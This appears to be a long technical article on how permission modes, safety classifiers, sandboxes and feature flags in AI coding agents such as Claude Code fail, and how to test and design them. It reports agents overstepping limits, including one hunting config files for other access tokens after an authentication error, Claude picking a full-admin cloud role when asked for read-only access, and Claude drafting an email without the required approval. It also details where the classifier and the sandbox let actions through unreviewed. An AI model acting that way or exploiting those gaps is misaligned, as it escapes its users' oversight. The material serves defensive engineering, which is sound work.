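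Refusing requests can also leave users uncertain. An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) turned down several requests, watched the agent try another approach, and could not tell whether it still stayed within the limit.

### How often is the classifier wrong?

Published miss rates for auto mode range from about 6% to 81%, mostly because the tests differ. Anthropic's earlier post used real cases in which Claude had overreached and synthetic attempts to send private data out. For the August announcement, the safety company Apollo Research inserted attacks into real coding sessions. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, used the hardest test, with 128 infrastructure requests that deliberately left the target, the scope or the risk unclear.

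| Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Apollo Research, synthetic attacks, after Anthropic's fixes | 7% |
| Anthropic, 1,053 commands from the tester study | 11% |
| Anthropic, 52 real cases of overreach | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues, actions the classifier reviewed | 70.3% |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions | 81.0% |

The 17% is based on about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their results and Anthropic's to the different workload and do not see a contradiction. They tested the product in April, and Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about the user's environment.

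They found that 36.8% of the 253 actions that changed something never reached the classifier, because these were file edits inside the project. This finding doesn't depend on how vague the requests were. When the usual command-line tool was missing, agents edited the underlying state files instead, with much the same effect. Most such edits still go unreviewed.

A miss rate also means little without a false alarm rate, since a classifier that blocked everything would miss nothing. Anthropic's first-stage filter missed 6.6% of the 52 real cases but wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. A second stage, which reconsiders actions the first one flags, cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic accepted more risk in exchange for fewer interruptions. Ji and colleagues measured a false alarm rate of 31.9% on the ambiguous tasks. The August post doesn't include a false alarm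 rate for the tester study.

Like people, the classifier also has trouble with commands that hide their effects. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran auto mode on tasks where a harmless-looking command started a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote files. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the tasks, compared with 71.6% when the same agent model ran with no approval step. On a broader set of tasks, the figures were 14.8% and 19.7%. The study used a GLM model as the agent and an OpenAI model as the classifier, and the runs without approval used different agent software, so the results are better evidence about judging commands by their text than about the product Anthropic ships.

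The August announcement also cites a test by Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, that is weaker evidence for auto mode than it looks. None of 720 attempts to hijack Claude with hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode, but only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in bypassPermissions mode, so the classifier had almost nothing left to stop. In a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than constant approval but wants more independent confirmation. Willison doubts that auto mode could stop a malicious software package that the project's own instructions tell the agent to run.

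The other result comes from real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, which came only from accounts that had agreed to share data. Users chose their own modes, perhaps for different kinds of work. The overall rates of harm would be equal if the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual ones. Some of the manual sessions probably also ran under broad allow rules, which would have let the harmful action through without a prompt.

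The evidence supports only the claim that the classifier catches more than a typical user clicking through prompts, not that it beats careful review. Anthropic conceded in its earlier post that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Is the classifier running?

In auto mode, users don't have to read each command, but they do have to know that a classifier is reading it. In Manual mode, they can suspect that the mode has changed if the agent stops asking for permission. That clue is missing in auto mode, which normally runs without prompts, as bypassPermissions does. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, the classifier blocks something in about 10% of sessions. At that rate, and if sessions are independent, a user would see no blocks in ten sessions about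 35% of the time (0.9^10), so a user can't reliably tell from a week without blocks whether the classifier is running.

The controls make the two modes easy to confuse. In the terminal, Shift+Tab steps through the modes, and when both are enabled, bypassPermissions comes just before auto. A user who wants auto but stops one press early has no classifier and almost no prompts. The status bar names the mode, but users may miss it, as pilots missed mode labels on displays they were looking at. Since version 2.1.247, the permission prompt for a shell command can also include an option that approves the command and switches the session to auto mode, so a user who approves prompts by reflex could switch modes the same way.

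A classifier that breaks down is less dangerous than one that was never on, because Claude Code denies any action for which Anthropic's server returns no verdict. If auto mode is unavailable, Claude Code falls back to Manual, which is easy to notice because the prompts return. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user has to decide. The user therefore takes over just after the classifier has repeatedly blocked actions, and approving the action turns auto mode back on. Such prompts are rare, so users may read them more carefully than routine ones, but Anthropic has not published how often users approve them.

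Users who don't want to rely on the label alone can check which model is reviewing their actions. Anthropic tells them to start a session with a debug log, have Claude run a harmless network command, and search the log for a line showing a request to the classifier. If the line is missing, the classifier may still be working, because in many sessions Anthropic's server now does the review without leaving that line. The user then has to check a separate status screen.

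## Can dangerous combinations be found before release?

A user can check a debug log to see whether the classifier is reviewing their session, but a vendor would rather find gaps in that review before release. A large program's settings combine in too many ways to test them all. Twenty on-off flags have 2^20, or 1,048,576, combinations, and adding six permission modes makes 6,291,456. At ten seconds each, testing them all would take about two years. Testers can instead run the program on a few well-chosen combinations, or search a simplified model of it.

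### Covering every pair of settings

Covering tests try every combination of any two settings instead of every combination of all of them. Three on-off flags have eight combinations, but four tests cover every pair:

| Test | Flag A | Flag B | Flag C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on |
| 4 | on | on | off |

Any two columns contain all four possibilities, so a fault that needs A on and B off will appear in test 3.

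With 20 on-off flags, eight tests are enough to cover every combination of settings for any two flags. One way to build them is to turn every flag off in the first test, then turn each flag on in four of the other seven, using a different set of four for each flag. Any two flags are on together at least once because four plus four is more than seven, and each is on at least once while the other is off because their sets differ. There are 35 ways to choose four tests from seven, so eight tests could cover up to 35 flags this way.

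Adding a mode setting with six values raises the minimum to 12 tests, because each mode has to occur with each flag both on and off. Twelve tests are also enough for 20 flags. The tester runs each mode twice, reversing every flag the second time. For the first runs, the tester chooses flag values so that any two flags match in at least one mode and differ in at least one other. At ten seconds each, the 12 tests take two minutes.

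Real programs don't allow every combination, for example because an administrator has disabled a mode. Finding the smallest set of tests is then computationally hard, so tools usually produce a fairly small one instead. *SeqTG* (2026) reports that with two standard tools, covering the last 10% of pairs took about 40% of the tests. A team that cuts its testing short should therefore run the tests involving safety flags first.

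Dependencies between flags, like those in Microsoft Office, can also make a test cover less than it appears to. If flag A stops the program from reading flag B, turning B on has no effect. Testers can check the logs to confirm that the program read each flag.

### How many settings does a real failure involve?

Pairwise tests are useful only if most failures need no more than two conditions at once. A condition can be a setting or an input, such as a microwave's power level or cooking time. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) counted the conditions behind 329 error reports from the development of a large NASA system for scientific data. They compared the results with earlier studies of 109 medical-device recalls and of bug reports for the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server.

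Bryce, Lei and colleagues (2010), in *Combinatorial Testing*, give the cumulative results:

| Conditions needed | Medical devices | Browser | Web server | NASA system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% |
| 2 or fewer | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% |
| 3 or fewer | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% |
| 4 or fewer | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% |
| 5 or fewer | 100% | 99% | 96% | 100% |
| 6 or fewer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

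Testing every pair would have triggered between 70% and 97% of these failures, but only 62% of a later set of network-security failures. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, warn that pairwise tests may miss 10% to 40% of bugs or more, and consider them insufficient for critical software. Covering every triple need not take many more tests. For 10 on-off settings it takes 13, compared with 1,024 for every combination. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a web page updated in 2024, still gives six as the most conditions usually needed to cause a failure, but doesn't guarantee that such tests will find every defect.

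These percentages may not apply to lost safety restrictions. The studies counted only failures that somebody had noticed and described well enough to analyze, which excluded 233 of the 342 medical-device recalls. A check that silently failed to run would rarely appear in such records. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo also caution that the method may work less well when a failure depends on the order of events, and an agent's mode often depends on what the user did earlier.

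### Why the tests must attempt forbidden actions

A covering table lists only settings, so the tester also has to choose what the program will do under those settings and know the correct result. The NIST guide calls working out the correct result the most glaring difficulty, and says the easiest approach is to see whether the program crashes. A crash check would not reveal a missing restriction, but the correct result for a restriction is easy to state. In plan mode, for example, the program must refuse every write, whatever the flag settings.

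In the imaginary agent, the file tool stops blocking writes in plan mode when bypass_available is true, and the shell tool stops blocking them when new_checker is false. Each fault depends on only two settings, the mode and one flag, so any set of tests that covers every pair of setting values will find both, provided each test tries to write with both tools.

If each test tries only one tool, the choice of tool becomes a third condition, and pairwise tests can miss both faults:

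| Test | Mode | bypass_available | new_checker | Tool tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | plan | false | false | File | Refused |
| 2 | plan | true | true | Shell | Refused |
| 3 | edit | true | true | File | Allowed |
| 4 | edit | false | true | Shell | Allowed |
| 5 | edit | true | false | Shell | Allowed |

These five tests cover every pair of values for the mode, the flags and the tool. The agent passes all five but still has both faults. Eight tests can cover every triple and would be certain to find both faults.

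When the settings are few and important, a team can test every combination. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, proposes doing this for permission rules. The tests would combine each kind of rule with each mode and each possible hook response, both with and without a danger warning from the automatic checker. The strictest refusal should take precedence in every case.

Joshi also checked whether Crewroom, a harness Joshi built, always makes its refusals before it consults the mode, hooks or automatic checker. It did not, despite the project's 1,126 test files. Crewroom met 11 of the 30 items on Joshi's checklist and failed 14, and Joshi did not test the other 5. Nobody else scored it, but a builder has little reason to exaggerate such failures.

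Crewroom's engine can run directly or through a connection to another program. The default test run included only the tests for running directly. Those tests all passed, while the tests for running through a connection were failing.

Joshi checks whether tests can detect a fault by putting a one-line mistake into a throwaway copy of the program and running them again. If they all still pass, a test is missing. In one trial, swapping the order of two results made 20 tests fail. For a permission mode, the obvious mistake to plant is deleting its check. Joshi also recommends a test that fails if any tool in the program's list lacks a declaration of what it may do. In the imaginary agent, this test could catch the backup tool, which nobody had thought of as writing to a file.

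### Can the user tell what will happen next?

A system can follow its rules and still surprise its users. Researchers look for such surprises by drawing the system as a state diagram, with boxes for its states and arrows for the events that move it between them. Degani, Kirlik and Shafto describe a complex system's status as the combination of all its active modes. An agent's state would therefore include its permission mode and the value of every flag that affects the agent.

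Andre and Degani use this approach, which Degani developed with Kirlik and Shafto, to explain why the cruise control sped up on the exit ramp. They divide the system into five levels:

| Level | Cruise control | Driver | If the driver lifts their foot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Controls the speed | The car slows |
| 2 | On, but not engaged | Controls the speed | The car slows |
| 3 | On, with a stored speed, after braking | Controls the speed | The car slows |
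| 4 | Engaged at a stored speed | Overrides it with the accelerator | The car slows to the stored speed, then cruise control takes over |
| 5 | Engaged and holding the speed | Idle | Their foot is already off |

Every change of level requires the driver to act at that moment, except the change from level 4 to level 5, which happens automatically when the car slows to the stored speed. The switches look the same at levels 2 and 4, so the driver can't tell from them which result to expect.

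This suggests a check that a computer can run on any state diagram. It finds states that look the same to the user, applies the same event to each, and reports any difference in the result. The imaginary agent fails this check because its status bar shows "plan mode: no writes" in four states, but an attempted write succeeds in only some of them.

Degani, Heymann and colleagues (2000), in *Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction*, distinguish an inadequate display from a user's inadequate understanding. They studied an airliner's autopilot in a flight simulator. If the pilot changes the target altitude while the aircraft is levelling off, the autopilot either accepts the new target or drops the altitude limit and keeps climbing or descending. The outcome depends on the altitude at which the aircraft began to level off. The displays they describe don't show this, so even a pilot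 who knew the rule would have to remember that altitude.

The opposite problem is also possible. If the imaginary agent's status bar showed "bypass available", the message would help only users who knew that the option cancels plan mode's block on edits.

Automated checks can find many such problems in a single design. In *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, Byrnes and Sturton (2019) examined adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to traffic. They found 52 transitions that broke at least one of their rules for keeping the driver informed. In another 23, the specification was ambiguous, so two manufacturers following it could build cars that behaved differently.

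### The autopilot that forgot its altitude limit

*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) models the pilot's belief as well as the machine. Its example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulated DC-9 and MD-88 aircraft. One crew was cleared to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain set that altitude, which armed an "altitude capture" function that was supposed to stop the climb there.

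Shortly after the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, the autopilot began its levelling-off manoeuvre. This disarmed the capture function, because the manoeuvre would bring the aircraft to the right altitude. A tenth of a second later the captain adjusted the rate of climb, which cancelled the manoeuvre. The autopilot now had no altitude limit, and the only warning was that one label had gone blank. As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, the captain remarked "Oops, it didn't arm". The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

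Rushby described the autopilot with two variables, its climb mode and whether capture was armed. A third variable recorded whether the pilot expected the aircraft to stop climbing at the set altitude, based on the plausible belief that capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches that altitude or the pilot turns capture off. The pilot was correct to expect the aircraft to stop if capture was armed or the aircraft was already levelling off, and incorrect otherwise. Not expecting it to stop was correct only if neither condition held.

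A program called Murφ then tried every possible sequence of button presses and flight events, looking for a state in which the belief was wrong. This method is called model checking. Murφ found the captain's problem in 0.24 seconds, but each of the first two repairs led to another surprise:

| Design | Sequence found | Pilot believes | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Arm capture, approach the altitude, select a rate of climb | The climb will stop | Climbs without a limit |
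| First repair | Arm capture, select "altitude hold" | Capture is still armed | Has disarmed it |
| Second repair | Arm capture, approach the altitude, press the capture button again | Capture is off | Levels off anyway |
| Third repair | None | Matches the autopilot | Matches the belief |

The first repair came from two researchers who had studied the same problem by hand. It caused a surprise that they did not report in their published analysis. Murφ checked all seven reachable states of the final version and found no disagreement.

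Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by letting the pilot's belief flip at random, which brought the errors back. Rushby then added a light showing whether capture was armed, and assumed the pilot would look at it before every action. With the light, no pilot action led to a surprise. The studies of mode labels show that real pilots don't check an indicator so reliably.

Rushby chose a problem that investigators already knew about, and did not claim that the model matched the real autopilot exactly. Rushby also assumed what the pilot believed. Someone using this method before release would have to guess what users will believe, perhaps from the manual, and could miss a misunderstanding that nobody expected.

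### Searching for a disagreement in plan mode

The imaginary agent has two modes and two on-off flags, so it has only eight states. Suppose the user believes the status bar. The rule to check is then "in plan mode, both tools refuse to write". If the user starts with the bypass option and selects plan mode, the search immediately finds a violation, because the file tool would allow a write. If the developers repair only that tool, the search next finds the states in which new_checker is off and the shell tool would allow a write. If both tools use one shared function to decide whether to allow a write, all eight states satisfy the rule.

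Unlike a table of settings, a search also covers the order of events. If an engineer adds a state to the model for "write approved but not finished", the search will find the sequence in which the program approves a write, the user switches to plan mode and the file then changes. But the search covers only what the engineer put in the model. If nobody included the backup tool, the search would report no errors even though that tool could still overwrite files in plan mode.

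### What does a language model change?

A language model may respond differently to the same request, but ordinary enforcement code returns the same result for the same settings and action. If one function decides whether a write is allowed, a test can call it directly without starting the agent. At a million calls a second, testing all 6,291,456 combinations of 20 flags and six modes would take about six seconds.

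Engineers can list and check every combination of flags and modes because each has a limited number of values. They can't list every possible shell command, so they can't check that the program recognizes every one that writes a file. Joshi's harness also failed on shell commands, because it could run a command without approval when it had not interpreted the command exactly as the shell would.

Testers can only estimate how often a model obeys an instruction. Suppose an agent follows "do not edit" in all 300 test runs. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% would still have a 5% chance of doing so (0.99^300), so the test can't confidently rule out rates below about 1%. Even at a failure rate of 0.1%, an agent would have a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 runs. Repeating the 300 runs under each of the 12 covering settings would take 3,600 runs, and the results might not apply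 to a new model, which could behave differently.

Joshi tried to stop a small model from writing its closing message twice. In ten runs of each version, adding an instruction to the prompt did not reduce the repetition, and neither did also rewording a tool's result, though ten runs could miss a modest improvement. A rule in the display code removed the duplicate.

Auto mode has both kinds of component. Engineers can check whether the program sends every command that needs review to the classifier, but they can only estimate how often the classifier's decision is right.

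A test of enforcement shouldn't depend on a real model attempting a forbidden action, because if the model obeys its instructions, the test will pass even when the block is missing. Joshi tests mostly with a fake model whose scripted replies can request the forbidden action every time.

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six agent frameworks without using a language model. Five of them can pause for a person's approval before an action. In all five, another action from the same step could run during the pause, so a person might refuse after the harm was done. When Khan had real models drive unmodified frameworks, an action ran during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. It happened every time a model requested the relevant combination of actions. But on more natural tasks from the benchmark τ-bench, the models made their changes one at a time and the fault did not appear. A team testing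 only with those tasks would probably have concluded that the approval step worked.

### Has anyone verified agents' permission code?

Verification means proving mathematically that a program, or a model of it, follows its rules in every case. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems that let users set an agent's permissions. Eleven used a formal language for their rules, but none used verified code to enforce them. Michael and Roesner argue that this code is worth verifying because it is a small part of an agent and must handle whatever the rest of the agent does.

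Khan built a separate program that holds an agent's actions until a person decides whether to allow them. Khan proved properties of a model of the program's decision-making core, and a model checker explored up to 75 million states. To link the model to the real code, Khan ran 12 million operations through both and found no differences. This is strong evidence that the model matches the code, but not a proof. The guarantee also applies only to actions that go through the program.

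Translating a user's wishes into formal rules can also introduce errors. *FAVA* (2026) uses an automated solver to check an agent's actions against rules such as "allow a commit only if the tests passed". Its guarantee doesn't cover the extraction of those rules from ordinary language. If the translation left out a restriction, the solver could apply the rules correctly and still approve an action the user had meant to forbid.

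*Aletheia* (2026) tests whether the written rules request more access than the agent needs. It splits each request into separate permissions, which testers can then examine one by one. For example, an instruction to upload a file becomes permissions to read the file, run a tool and connect to a network address.

Developers still need to test the finished product. In May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents by setting permissions and observing what the agents did. With "Needs approval" selected in the Claude chatbot, Claude created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log marked the request as not requiring approval. Claude said it had inferred permission from their prompt. They could not confirm how the product made the decision because its code is not public, but the log showed that the setting's name did not match what the product did.

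## Which designs keep a restriction in force?

Tests like these find gaps in a finished product. Good design can prevent some gaps and limit the damage from the rest. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight principles for software that controls access to stored data.

One principle, complete mediation, is to check every access, including those during startup, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. The imaginary agent's backup tool broke it by overwriting files without checking the mode. Another, fail-safe defaults, is to refuse an action unless a rule permits it. In code, the difference can be one line:

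```
// refuse known writers
if (mode == "plan" && writers.has(tool)) return refuse();

// allow only known readers
if (mode == "plan" && !readers.has(tool)) return refuse();
```

Suppose a developer adds the backup tool and forgets to put it on either list. The first version lets it overwrite files in plan mode, and the second blocks it. If the forgotten tool is a harmless search tool, the second version blocks that too, and somebody soon complains. Saltzer and Schroeder prefer the second version because its mistakes usually block legitimate work, so people find them quickly. Mistakes in the first version let actions through and may go unnoticed in normal use.

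They offered the principles as warnings, not absolute rules. To prove that a system prevents every unauthorized action, its designers would have to anticipate every possible threat. Since any one defence may have a gap, it makes sense to combine several. The table ranks them by how much else can go wrong in the agent before they fail:

| Defence | Faults it covers | Main cost | Has anyone measured it in agents? |
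|---|---|---|---|
| Limited credentials and isolation | Any wrong mode or missing check inside the agent | Setup work, and some tasks become impossible | Its effect on the number of prompts, not on harm |
| Rules that apply in every mode | A wrong or misunderstood mode | Some legitimate work is off limits | No |
| One enforcement point | Routes with no check, or with different checks | One bug affects every tool | In small experiments |
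| Refusal when a check gives no answer | A broken or unreachable check | Work stops during faults | False alarms, but not how users react to outages |
| Checking again after a change | Outdated approvals and looser helpers | Extra prompts and reviews | No |
| Rules for managing flags | Reused names, forgotten flags, bad defaults | Developers' time | No; the support comes from interviews and accidents |
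| Better displays | False beliefs about the mode | Users' attention | No; the research is on pilots |

### Keep production out of reach

The strongest defence is to withhold the access an agent would need to cause the harm. If its database login can read production data but not change it, the agent can't use that login to delete a customer's record in any mode, even if other checks fail. Saltzer and Schroeder call this least privilege, meaning that each program and user should have only the access the job requires.

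In the cloud version of Claude Code, the agent never holds the user's real GitHub credentials. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a proxy program outside the sandbox that handles every exchange with the code repository. The proxy checks the agent's limited credential and the contents of the request, including whether it pushes only to the configured branch. It then adds the real credential and forwards the request. Unlike a deny rule, the proxy examines the request itself, so the wording of the command doesn't matter.

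Limiting an agent's login is less useful if the agent can find another login with more access. In an example that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, an agent got an authentication error and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens. In another case, Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. Auto mode's classifier caught the mismatch. If Claude's own login had lacked permission to grant that role, the outcome would not have depended on the classifier.

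On a user's own computer, a sandbox can provide similar protection, but Claude Code's is off by default and covers only shell commands. According to Anthropic, the built-in file tools, users' hooks and local tool servers run outside it. Blocking sandboxed commands from reading a folder therefore does not block the agent's Read tool.

The default settings also let commands run outside the sandbox in two cases. If the sandbox can't start, for example because a package is missing, Claude Code runs the commands without it. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside. In bypassPermissions mode the retry runs without a prompt, and in other modes an existing allow rule for the command can approve it. The sandbox's protection therefore depends partly on the mode. An administrator can prevent both cases by setting `failIfUnavailable` to true and `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to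 false. Running the whole program in a container or virtual machine puts the file tools and hooks inside the same boundary as the commands.

Users can test the sandbox by asking Claude to create a file in a folder that should be off limits. Typing a command to create the file themselves doesn't test it, because users' own commands usually run outside the sandbox.

Anthropic reported that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. This is good evidence of convenience, but it doesn't show how much harm the sandbox prevented. Anthropic also calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability, and tasks that need the network or the host computer break the isolation.

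### Restrictions that no mode can lift

A rule that applies in every mode still holds when the user is mistaken about which mode is active. Deny rules in Claude Code mostly work this way, apart from the exception for mods. On 30 October 2026 Anthropic added a setting, `blockWritesOutsideWorkingDirectories`, that stops the file-editing tools from writing outside the session's working folders in every permission mode. It doesn't cover shell commands, so a user who wants the same limit on those also needs the sandbox.

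A restriction's name may not show whether switching modes can lift it. Auto mode's classifier is designed never to approve actions covered by "hard denies", such as sending secrets to an outside service, even if the user asks. But Anthropic tells users who want to run such an action to switch out of auto mode or run it themselves. An administrator who wants the limit to stay in force after a mode change has to write it as a deny rule or enforce it outside the agent.

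Rules also need protection from the agent, which could remove a deny rule before the next session if it can edit its own settings file. Claude Code keeps a list of protected files, including its settings and the scripts that run when a shell starts. Allow rules in settings files can't approve changes to these files in advance, but in bypassPermissions mode the agent can normally edit them without asking. According to Anthropic, the new write limit prevents the file-editing tools from changing settings files in any mode.

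These rules reduce flexibility somewhat. A developer who needs to edit one file in another folder has to add that folder to the session or remove the limit, and might remove it permanently. A narrow rule against a few severe actions is more likely to stay in force than a broad one that people run into every day.

### One enforcement point, outside the model

The imaginary agent's shared function gave both main tools the same check, but the backup tool still bypassed it. Moving the check into the code that runs every tool solves this:

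```
function runTool(tool, input, agent) {
  if (!allowed(tool, input, agent.mode)) return refuse();
  return tool.run(input);
}
```

If only one function can run tools, and it checks the restriction first, a new tool gets the check automatically. An agent with 43 tools then has one call site to get right instead of 43.

Automated analysis can help confirm that nothing bypasses the check. *Complete Authorization*, a section of a computer-security paper, explains that every path to a controlled operation must pass the required checks first. According to the section, this is straightforward to verify once a program has complete mediation, and the difficult part is finding out which checks each operation requires. An analysis tool could confirm that a check comes before every `disk.write`, but a person still has to decide that restoring a backup should count as writing.

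One check per tool may still be too few if a tool can perform many actions. Claude Code has an optional Code Mode, in which Claude writes a program that calls other tools. Anthropic says that the classifier reviews this program once, before it runs, and doesn't review the tool calls inside it. The classifier therefore has to predict what the program will do, which is harder than judging each action as it comes. Deny rules still apply to the calls inside the program, but Claude can run shell commands in forms that the rules don't match.

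The evidence for enforcing restrictions outside the model is encouraging but limited. Dhuri's gate blocked every forbidden request that reached it, but all of those requests came from one agent.

A single enforcement point is also a single point of failure. A bug in `allowed` could open every tool at once, whereas a bug in one of many separate checks might open only one tool. Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles supports this objection. They advise designers to minimize the machinery that all users share, because that machinery has to satisfy everyone and a mistake in it can harm everyone.

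A bug in one shared check is easier to find than bugs scattered across many separate checks. If the shared function `allowed` stops blocking writes, one attempted write through the main file tool will reveal it, while separate checks need a test for every tool. Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend keeping protection code small enough to inspect line by line, which is more realistic for one function than for 43. The best protection against a bug in the shared function is a second barrier of a different kind, such as a sandbox or a limited credential, because a second copy of the function would have the same bug.

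### Refuse when the check has no answer

In auto mode, Claude Code can ask Anthropic's server to review an action instead of sending its own requests to the classifier. In sessions with telemetry or feature flags off, Claude Code used to fall back to its built-in classifier when the server couldn't review an action. Anthropic changed this on 6 November 2026, and Claude Code now asks the user about the action or denies it. The change doesn't apply to sessions on Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex or Microsoft Foundry, and a user can keep the old behavior by setting `CLAUDE_CODE_AUTO_MODE_SERVER=0`.

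The change also covers companies that send requests through a gateway, a server of their own that relays traffic to the model. But on 24 November, Anthropic still listed gateways among the common causes of a fallback to Claude Code's own classifier. Companies that use a gateway should test whether it causes this fallback.

Failing closed can stop useful work for reasons unrelated to the action. Before Claude Code version 2.1.216, an expired login token made every classifier request fail, so auto mode denied every action it was supposed to check until something refreshed the token. Claude Code now refreshes the token and tries again. Anthropic lists other causes of a missing verdict, including timeouts, conversations too long for the check, and gateways that cut responses short. After ten responses in a row without a verdict, auto mode stops the agent's turn.

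A user who can't get work done because the checker is broken may turn it off. Anthropic suggests switching to another mode and approving the actions by hand, but a frustrated user could choose bypassPermissions, the mode in which a quarter of interactive sessions already start. There are no published figures on how often outages lead people to do this. Anthropic reports that Gusto adopted auto mode because its engineers, tired of permission prompts, were moving toward bypassing checks entirely. This is one customer's story in a product announcement, but it supports the idea that too much friction can weaken security.

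Designers can make false alarms less disruptive by blocking only the flagged action instead of ending the session. In Anthropic's test on its own staff's tool calls, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless calls. If every false alarm ended the session, and false alarms were independent, a session with 200 harmless calls would have a 55% chance of ending early (1 − 0.996^200). Auto mode instead returns the refusal to Claude, which usually finds another way to do the task.

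An agent that looks for another way after a block may find one that the check misses. Claude Code tells the model not to work around a block, but this is only an instruction. The user takes over after three blocks in a row, which provides some enforcement.

Since version 2.1.281, Claude Code's terminal prompt for deleting a critical directory in auto or bypassPermissions mode has shown a two-minute countdown. If nobody answers, the program denies the command and the agent continues with other work, so the restriction holds without halting an unattended session. After three unanswered prompts, the program denies such deletions immediately until the user sends a new message.

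### Check again when something changes

Programs often save time by storing the result of a permission check. Saltzer and Schroeder advise designers to be skeptical of this, because the program has to update every stored result when someone's permissions change.

In September 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude Code reused the classifier's approval of a network address until new content entered the conversation, and it discarded all remembered decisions if the user changed the mode or the rules. By November, Claude had to name the addresses each sandboxed command needed. The classifier now reviews them together with the command, and its approval covers only that command.

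Three other protections in auto mode follow the same principle:

- **Mode changes.** As described earlier, Claude Code discards a verdict that no longer fits the session's mode.
- **Changed actions.** If a hook alters an action after the server has reviewed it, Claude Code can deny the altered version. Claude can submit the action again for a new review.
- **Helpers.** Claude Code ignores any mode in a helper's own configuration and applies the main session's rules to each of its actions.

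The classifier also reviews a helper's task before the helper starts. Anthropic explains that inside the helper, the main agent's instructions take the place of the user's messages, so even a task the user never wanted would look authorized. The classifier reviews the helper's work again when it finishes, but if it finds a problem, it only adds a warning to the report, and the helper may already have done damage by then.

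Claude Code suspends broad allow rules when a session enters auto mode, though Anthropic acknowledges that its list of such rules will inevitably be incomplete.

Leaving auto mode restores the allow rules. If a user has a rule that allows all Python commands and switches from auto to Manual for closer control, those commands then run with no prompt and no classifier review. Manual mode seems stricter, but it is looser than auto mode for these commands. Users who want Manual mode to ask about everything have to delete such rules.

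It is also hard to decide what should happen to work in progress when someone withdraws permission. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a file owner who withdraws access while another person is using the file. Letting that person finish may expose sensitive data, but stopping them immediately may disrupt their work. Claude Code now ends auto mode immediately in running sessions when an administrator turns it off.

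### Manage safety flags separately

Most flags can't turn off a restriction, so a vendor can apply stricter rules to the few that can. The studies of flags did not test whether particular rules prevent failures, so the rules below are good practice based mainly on how past failures happened.

Every flag needs an owner and an expiry date. A team is a better owner than one person, who may leave. For an ordinary release flag, the build can fail after the expiry date until someone removes the flag. For a safety flag, the check should always stay on after the expiry date, and the owner should have to make it permanent or explain why the flag still has to exist.

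Developers should never reuse a flag's name, and an automated test can enforce this by comparing new names with a list of retired ones. This rule matters even more for programs on users' computers than it did on Knight's eight servers, because some users will keep running old versions for months, and in those versions a reused flag would still have its old meaning.

Developers should remove dead code at least one release before they add anything that could activate it. Knight planned to do both in the same update, so rolling back that update restored Power Peg. If Knight had removed Power Peg in an earlier release, it could have safely rolled back to the previous version.

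Agents now do some of the work of removing old feature flags, and they could remove a safety check along with a flag. By default, auto mode's classifier is meant to block agents from deleting or disabling tests that check security behavior and from changing flags in production. These blocks help, but the classifier makes mistakes, so a person should still review any change to a safety flag.

Safety flags also need a safe built-in value, because a session that doesn't fetch its flags will use that value instead of the server's.

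Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, separation of privilege, requires two keys held by different people. For a safety flag, this could mean a second person must approve any change. That would slow an emergency response, so a sensible version lets one person tighten a restriction but requires two to loosen it.

A team needs to rehearse a kill switch on every kind of rule or feature it can turn off, because Cloudflare's failed on a kind its engineers had never tried. The team also has to decide how the agent will run after the switch is used. When Anthropic turns off auto mode from its servers, new sessions fall back to Manual, so a person still reviews the actions. If the switch turned off only the classifier and left the rest of auto mode running, actions would run without that review. During a rehearsal, the team should attempt a forbidden action after using the switch.

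### Show what the program will block

A display is the weakest defence because it helps only if somebody looks at it and understands it. It can at least be accurate. The status bar should get its information from the enforcement point, not from the setting that a user or administrator requested. For the imaginary agent, a better label than "plan mode: no writes" might be:

```
plan mode | file tool: BLOCKED | shell writes: ALLOWED
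```

The program would produce this label by calling `allowed` for each tool. If a flag unblocked one of the tools, the label would change even though the mode had not.

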